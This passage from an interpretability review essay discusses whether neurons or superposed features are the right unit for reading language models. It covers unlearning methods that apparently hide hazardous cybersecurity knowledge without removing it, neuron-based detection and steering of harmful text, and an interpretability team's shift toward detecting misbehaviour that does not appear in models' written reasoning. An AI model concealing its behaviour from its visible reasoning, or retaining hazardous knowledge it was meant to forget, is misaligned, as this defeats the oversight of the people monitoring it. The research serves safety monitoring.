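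Unlearning also seems to leave knowledge behind in large models, as it did in MNIST classifiers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to examine language models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Superposition itself remains in dispute. The toy model would be consistent with the newer results if superposition happened in the residual stream and not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this view for models that are using nearly all their capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create more interference than the model would probably have the capacity to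 correct. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting MLPs into parts, which found fewer working parts than neurons.

This would fit the main version of the toy model, whose hidden values have no activation function and so resemble the residual stream more than neurons. It would also mean that researchers were right to expect trouble when reading the residual stream directly, but shouldn't have treated the toy result as a reason to give up on neurons. The evidence isn't strong enough to settle the question. Cammarata's retrained classifiers show that one famous example had another cause. But most of the evidence on language models comes from a few model families, and testingthewaters' doubts about unusual text apply to nearly all of it.

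Neurons can be useful before researchers settle whether they are the right basic unit for interpreting models. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without any extra training detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The choice of basic unit has also become less pressing at Anthropic, where much of the work on superposition and sparse autoencoders began. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that the interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term plan of breaking models down into interpretable components. The team now puts more effort into detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in models' written reasoning, and into finding out why unwanted behaviour occurs.
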